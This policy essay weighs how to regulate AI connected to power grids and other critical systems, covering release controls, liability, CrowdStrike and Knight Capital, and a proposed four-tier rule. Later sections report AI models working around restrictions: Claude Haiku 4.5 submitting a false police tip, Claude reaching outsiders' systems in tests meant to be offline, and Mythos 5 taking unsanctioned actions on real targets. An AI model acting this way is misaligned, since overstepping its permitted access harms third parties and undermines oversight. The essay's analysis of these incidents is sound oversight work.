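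The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need to start building the staff and institutions to oversee very powerful AI before it arrives, because this takes years.

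The dilemma is milder when an AI system is being connected to a single power grid, because the utility can first insist on a year of shadow running, in which the system's outputs are recorded but control nothing. It is too late to require such a trial for a model that millions of people already use.

### Resilience instead of permission

Arvind Narayanan, who signed the 2024 statement, and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue against prior approval in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base a licence on it. Insurers can price car accidents using records of millions of them, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. There is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by factors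 of ten or more.

They also argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts. To counter AI-assisted bioterrorism, for example, they would screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials, which also helps against terrorists who don't use AI. To counter hackers, they would give schools, hospitals and power grids better tools to find their own weaknesses. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency for high-stakes systems.

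Their follow-up essay from May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, names three features that should make an intervention harder to justify:

- it responds to predicted harm instead of harm that has happened;
- it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals misuse;
- it bypasses the normal process of making laws.

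A rule for the switching model would have the first feature. But a utility that connects a model to its breakers is directly responsible for the consequences, and a legislature could pass the rule in the ordinary way. The objection therefore applies much more to licensing a chatbot than to licensing a connection like this one.

Probabilities are also easier to estimate for a power grid, where engineers have failure records and can test an interlock, than for nuclear command. Resilience is a good answer to harm that people can repair, such as damage from a computer virus, but a society cannot be resilient to nuclear war in the same way.

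### Affirmative safety

The opposite position is that developers should have to prove their systems are safe. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the regulator choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that the developer show its activities stay below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, one in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

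Developers could offer evidence about the model's behaviour, its internal workings and how they built it, and about the company itself, such as its security and emergency plans. One behavioural test is a "sandwiching" experiment. Someone without expertise trains a model by rating its answers, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or only how to please the novice. A utility could have trainees rate the control-room adviser's answers and senior engineers check what it learned.

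In a harder test, the developer receives a set of models that give the same answers and has to identify, from their internal activity alone, which ones would disobey if they thought nobody was watching. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research of this kind couldn't yet add much to a safety argument. Donnelly and colleagues' detectors failed in 2026, which suggests that the task is still difficult.

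The proposal is clear about who must supply the evidence, but less clear about how much is enough. Its limits have no time period. If a limit of one in 100,000 applied to each new model and developers released 100 models a year, the chance of at least one such disaster within ten years could reach about 1%. No test can currently show that a large general-purpose model meets this limit, so a regulator who enforced it strictly would in practice ban such models.

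That result may be acceptable for a particular use of a model. EASA already keeps learned components out of aircraft functions whose failure would be catastrophic, and airliners fly without them. But if the same standard applied to every use of a model, it would also stop the model from summarising maintenance logs. The grid operator can meet a strict limit with relays and interlocks, an option that a chatbot developer doesn't have.

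### What the law asks of frontier developers

| | Models covered | What the developer must do | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep records, report serious incidents | Not in advance; the European Commission can restrict or recall a model later |
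| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; larger companies must also publish a safety framework | No; the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days | No; fines reach $3 million for repeat violations |
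| US federal framework, 2026 | Those with advanced hacking abilities, as judged by the National Security Agency | Nothing compulsory | Officially no |

None of these laws puts the full burden of proof on developers, because a developer can release a model without first convincing anyone outside the company. The EU AI Act comes closest, since it requires an assessment whatever the model's intended use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this requirement with the Act's "high-risk" category, which depends on the use. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that the duty to report incidents has important limits and that serious incidents could go unreported.

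California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their own standards and follow them. The state doesn't decide whether those standards are strict enough. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition.

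At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It hasn't become law. Developers can't escape a ban by producing better evidence, so the government should have to make a strong case for one.

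### The American release controls of 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to build a classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for models that exceed a threshold. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

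Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's statement in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

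The legal basis looks weak. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. The letter didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. It is also doubtful that answering someone's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model's code or weights. At least one company has sued.

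The controls ended after less than three weeks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations. By then OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company received approval for a wide release on 8 July.

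Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026). A White House official denied approving releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026). Conner's description seems fair, at least for June and July. OpenAI's agreement was hardly voluntary, since the company could see what had happened to a competitor two weeks earlier.

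The arrangement assigns the burden of proof poorly. Anthropic had to satisfy the government before its models could return, but no published rule told it what evidence would be enough. An aircraft maker, by contrast, knows which 71 objectives its most critical software must meet. The government didn't have to justify its decision in public either. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the order wasn't based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but hadn't published it by mid-October.

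Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that some executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now consider these improvised controls worse than anything President Biden proposed.

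The federal test also covers only hacking ability, not whether a model gives good advice in a control room. The June order encourages officials to help local utilities get access to the most capable models to strengthen their cyber defences. A utility could pass such a model on to its grid operators without triggering any federal review of how well it switches breakers.

### The costs of prior approval

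Delay is the most obvious drawback of reviewing models before release. If freely available models are six months behind the best ones, a 90-day review uses up half of a new model's lead, and a 30-day review a sixth. Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could help Chinese competitors. But delay also gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare before attackers get the same tools. For that reason, even Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention.

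Requiring approval also favours large companies. If the evidence costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with $20 million spends a quarter. California's revenue threshold protects small companies from part of this cost. But a similar threshold would be a bad idea for dangerous connections, because a small vendor's model can open the wrong breaker as easily as a large vendor's.

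If a strict approval system left fewer vendors, more sites would run the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Strict approval could therefore make each model safer but increase the chance that many sites fail from the same cause. A grid regulator could limit how much of the network depends on a single model.

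Another risk is capture, in which companies gain control over the agency that regulates them. They might do this by swamping regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. This is mildly reassuring, but citation counts don't measure influence, and earlier studies of other regulations found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on the final rules. Companies can also lobby in private, and a regulator that depends on a vendor's own tests has little to compare them with.

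Politicians may also abuse the power to restrict AI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical administration that gives early access to one party's national committee and refuses it to the other's. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. These worries are a stronger argument against secret discretion than against making developers prove safety, because an official who must apply a published limit and give reasons has less room to punish an enemy.

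In the United States, the Constitution might also shift the burden back to the government. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that a film censor must promptly go to court and prove that a film lacks legal protection before banning it. Courts haven't settled whether a model's weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Requiring a licence to operate circuit breakers should be easier to defend, because the utility could still publish or read whatever it liked.

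### Liability after the harm

A government could skip prior approval and make companies pay for the damage they cause. This avoids delay, and officials don't have to predict which systems are dangerous. But in an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

Courts can require more than an industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court faulted the owner because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A utility that left out a cheap interlock couldn't defend itself just by showing that other utilities had left it out too. For similar reasons, voluntary standards such as the US government's AI risk framework may carry legal weight.

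Liability is a weak deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose an interlock costs $3 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion blackout by one in 1,000. It prevents $10 million of expected damage a year, so society should want it. But a vendor with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the interlock reduces its expected losses by only $1 million a year, and the vendor saves money by leaving it out.

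Compulsory insurance can narrow that gap because it gives the insurer a reason to insist on the interlock. The US nuclear industry has had a version of compulsory insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available. That cap is now about $16 billion, while the Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

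Victims may also struggle to prove what caused the harm, particularly if the utility can't reconstruct what its AI did. In early 2025, the European Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability directive that would have let courts presume the causal link in some cases. A broader directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company then has to rebut the presumption, so it bears part of the burden of proof once the harm has happened.

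The threat of lawsuits can reduce the amount of evidence available. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer might find the document. An engineer who notices that the switching model ignores a certain alarm might then call a colleague instead of filing a report. Liability therefore works better alongside a legal duty to keep records.

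For the log job, record-keeping and liability may be enough, since most errors are small and a court can award compensation for them. The switching job also needs evidence before the AI is connected, because the damage could exceed what the vendor can pay. Liability would help almost not at all in nuclear command, since no court could compensate the victims of a nuclear war.

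## Can a rule based on connections work for general-purpose AI?

Aviation and medical regulators usually approve a fixed product for a stated use. A flight-control program stays the same until its maker applies to change it, and the regulator knows which aircraft carry it. A general-purpose AI model is harder to approve this way. The vendor that supplies the grid operator may sell the same model to hospitals, banks and other utilities, and may update it for all of them on the same day. If the model has a web browser or an email account, it may also reach systems that nobody listed when the operator approved it.

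A rule based on connections would have to keep up with all of this. Two software failures and a recent series of AI incidents suggest how it could go wrong.

### CrowdStrike's uncertified update

The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in Britain alone.

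CrowdStrike puts each new Windows version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests. The July update, however, was a file of rules for recognising attacks, not a new version. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes the file as "configuration data", and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) says the company sent it out "as part of regular operations".

The fault dated from February, when a new version of Falcon began supplying 20 values to a type of rule designed for 21. The test rules and the first few updates accepted anything in the 21st place, so Falcon didn't need to read it. The July file required Falcon to read the missing value, and Windows crashed when it tried. CrowdStrike had run the file through a checking program, but that program was also written as if Falcon supplied 21 values. The company hadn't tried the file on a small group of customers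 first.

An AI vendor could make a similar mistake by certifying a model's weights and treating its written instructions as mere settings. A new paragraph of instructions can change the grid adviser's recommendations as much as new weights can.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers already work under a rule based on a connection. Since July 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to control the risks of that access. They must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. These duties apply whatever software the broker uses.

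Knight Capital, a large American broker, broke the rule within 13 months of it taking effect. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and hadn't retested the function.

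When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the old function started and kept sending orders. Over 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers send unwanted orders too.

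Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The SEC found that neither this assessment nor the later reviews addressed the possibility that the order-routing system itself might malfunction. The rule covered the right connection, but Knight judged its own evidence. SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

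### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds: running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on one of Claude's own tools.

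In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later.

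Anthropic says that in most cases Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It calls the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it found or how many test runs it examined, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour.

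### How a tier can be wrong

If a regulator sorts AI connections into tiers and requires more evidence for the higher ones, a system's owner has a reason to choose a low tier, because the owner pays for the evidence. Boeing classified MCAS on the 737 MAX too low, and the word "configuration" had a similar effect at CrowdStrike, whether or not anyone chose the word for that reason. A regulator could instead start every connection in a high tier and require the owner to prove that a lower one is right.

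A model can also influence a system that could cause a catastrophe without being connected to it. For example, an engineer might use an AI coding assistant to write software for a power grid's interlock, which blocks dangerous commands. The assistant has no access to the grid, but its mistake could end up in the safeguard. If the same model is also used for switching on the grid, it might overlook the same dangerous command in both roles. An inspector who looks only at network diagrams would miss the coding assistant's influence.

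A rule can't trace indirect influence indefinitely, since almost any email could eventually affect how someone runs a power grid. A workable test might be whether the AI's output can change an action or a safeguard before anyone checks that output against an independent source. The coding assistant would meet that test if nobody else reviewed and tested its code, but a model that drafts the staff newsletter wouldn't.

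Access often grows after approval, too. During a staff shortage, a manager might temporarily let the control-room adviser operate a few breakers, then never withdraw the permission. An expiry date on every permission would help, but access can also be wider than its owner believes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude got into outsiders' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline but had a live internet connection because of a configuration mistake.

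Even when testers know about the connection, a model may use it in ways they didn't approve. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A tier should therefore depend on what the model could reach, and the owner's instructions are weak evidence of that.

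Finally, many harmless uses can share one fault. Suppose 1,000 small sites run the same model and each fails on average once in 1,000 years. If the failures are independent, operators see about one a year and can easily cope. If they all come from bad updates, there may be no failures for centuries, and then all 1,000 sites fail on the same day. Both cases average one site failure a year, and an inspector who visits one site at a time can't tell them apart.

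### What capability grading catches and misses

AI companies' capability thresholds avoid some of these problems because they apply to the model wherever it is used, so nobody has to find every connection first. Unlike a rule based on connections, they also deal properly with a dangerous model that has no connections.

Suppose ten of a chatbot's 100 million users seriously want to make a biological weapon. If the chatbot raises each of those users' yearly chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the expected rate of attacks rises from one every 1,000 years to one every ten years. The chatbot isn't connected to any laboratory, so a rule based on connections would put it in the lowest tier.

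Suppose an ordinary model with no dangerous knowledge operates circuit breakers on a power grid. It fails seriously once a year, and its safeguards stop nine in ten of those failures. It would also cause a catastrophe, in this case a major blackout, about once every ten years, but no capability threshold would apply to it.

| Use | Grading by capability | Grading by connection |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that could help a stranger make a weapon | Extra safeguards | Lowest tier |
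| Ordinary model that switches breakers | Probably nothing extra | High tier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on random web pages | Probably nothing extra | Depends on whether anyone considered the forms it could submit |
| Expert hacking model that looks for intruders in a control room's network | Extra safeguards | High tier, if the model could get from the network to the equipment |

The last row is a reason to use both methods together. A password may be enough to keep a weak model away from the breakers, but a model that is good at hacking might get past it. The more capable the model, the more evidence the operator needs that a barrier will stop it.

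A developer can also vary the safeguards according to the user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model that Anthropic released under two names in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A test of the underlying model's abilities would give the same result for both products, even though Fable gives the public much less help with dangerous tasks.

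This makes sense for misuse, since a security team has good reasons to ask questions that Anthropic wouldn't want to answer for everyone. But it doesn't address the model's own mistakes. A trustworthy user can still connect a model to the wrong equipment, and some of the organisations with the best case for using Mythos may be those defending power grids and laboratories. The less restricted version might therefore be closest to the systems where a failure could be catastrophic.

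Access based on the user also fails if the developer misjudges who the users are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help didn't run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had this unfiltered access. Outside vendors had vetted them, many inadequately. Anthropic had meant the setting that turned off the filters only for internal use. The setting also turned off the logs, so any misuse would be harder to find.

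### An illustrative rule with four tiers

The table below is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. At every tier, the organisation that wants to make the connection carries the burden of proof. The standard of proof rises with each tier, and the kind of evidence also changes.

| Tier | Connection | Evidence | Reviewer | Changes that reopen approval | No deployment if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
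| 1 | People have days to check the output before it matters | A list of what the model can reach, and checks on a sample of its work | The organisation itself | A new job or tool | Nobody can say what the model can reach |
| 2 | People act on the output within minutes or hours, or can easily undo what the model does | Shadow running, and exercises with bad recommendations | An outside auditor | Also a new model version, new instructions or fewer staff | Staff haven't shown that they catch enough errors |
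| 3 | The model could do great damage before anyone stopped it | Tests of a separate barrier, and a staged release | The regulator | Also a change to the barrier, or many more sites | The barrier hasn't met its failure limit in tests |
| 4 | One error could kill very many people | An argument that holds even if the model does the worst thing it can | The regulator, after hearing a separate team argue against approval | Any change | The argument depends on the model behaving well |

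For the grid operator, the log job belongs in Tier 1, the adviser in Tier 2 and the switching job in Tier 3. The adviser's safety case already includes the evidence for Tier 2. The switching job would need the tested interlock and its own shadow running.

A model that could authorise a nuclear launch would be in Tier 4 and could never pass, because the worst thing it could do is start a war. A model that plans experiments in a high-containment laboratory might pass if the robots it controls cannot physically reach the dangerous stocks.

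The regulator should set the tier before giving credit for any barrier. Otherwise the grid operator could say that its interlock makes the switching job harmless, move the job down to Tier 1, and never have to test the interlock.

The rule needs two further provisions. All the sites that one update can change at once should count as a single connection, which deals with the shared fault. Capability thresholds should also apply at every tier, even to a chatbot with no connections. If a model is above a threshold for hacking, the list of systems it can reach should come from tests in which it tries to get past its restrictions. For a weaker model, a record of its permissions may be enough.

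### The three cases under this rule

CrowdStrike's update would have been in Tier 3 because, although one crashed office computer is only a nuisance, a single file could crash millions of machines at once. A staged release would probably have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one computer in 1,000, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided that the company noticed the crashes before sending the file to the rest. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive these files.

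The regulator could approve CrowdStrike's release procedure once and let the company send out any file that follows it. Requiring approval for each file would be a mistake, because CrowdStrike issues them to keep up with new attacks. An AI vendor could use the same arrangement for small updates, but a major new version would still need its own evidence.

Knight's trading system would also have been in Tier 3, since it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars before staff understood the problem. The unwanted trades built up in an account with a $2 million limit, which would have been a simple barrier if Knight had connected it to anything that could stop orders. After 45 minutes, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At that average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders that left the system with those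 that had entered it.

A regulator who asked to see the barrier tested would probably have found that none existed. But the SEC's rule already called for automatic limits of this kind, so a better-written rule alone wouldn't have helped Knight. An outside review before the connection went live would have made the difference.

Claude Haiku 4.5 would have failed at Tier 1, because nobody can list every form on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic would have had to block the model from submitting forms or give it copies of the websites. Either measure would have stopped the false tip.

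It is less clear whether that would have been worth it. The police website's own filtering kept the tip from detectives, and the other incidents also did little harm. Anthropic deliberately allows web access in some tests to see how Claude handles real tasks, and a model that has practised only on copies may behave differently on the real web. For ordinary browsing, a less burdensome requirement might be to log every form the model submits and notify the website's owner quickly. Owners have no part in the decision to connect a model to their websites, so prompt notice may be their only chance to correct an error.

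### What the rule would cost

Repeating approvals would take a lot of time. Suppose a utility has ten AI systems in Tier 2 or above, and the vendors update each of them twice a year. If one team needs two weeks to repeat the exercises for each update, it will spend 40 weeks a year on them. Until the team finishes testing an update, the control room has to keep using the old version, which may have a fault that the new one fixes. The utility could reduce the work by accepting fewer updates or by repeating only the exercises that a change might affect, though it's hard to know which exercises to repeat for a language model.

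The tiers would also give companies a reason to add people who do very little. If a utility hired someone to click "approve" on every switching command, it could try to move the job from Tier 3 to Tier 2. The exercises should reveal this, because a person who approves everything will also approve the bad recommendations. But the utility would have to run the exercises at the normal pace of work, which may give a tired employee only a few seconds for each command.

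Small organisations would find all of this harder than large ones. A rural utility may have no staff who can run shadow trials, so it might go without an AI adviser that would have prevented some human errors. Several utilities could share the cost of testing a model, though each would still have to test its own staff and relays.

The regulator would need the vendors' customer lists to count the sites that share a model, and vendors may regard those lists as trade secrets. An attacker who obtained a complete list could also work out which update to tamper with to disrupt the most sites, so the regulator would have to protect the list about as carefully as the control rooms on it.
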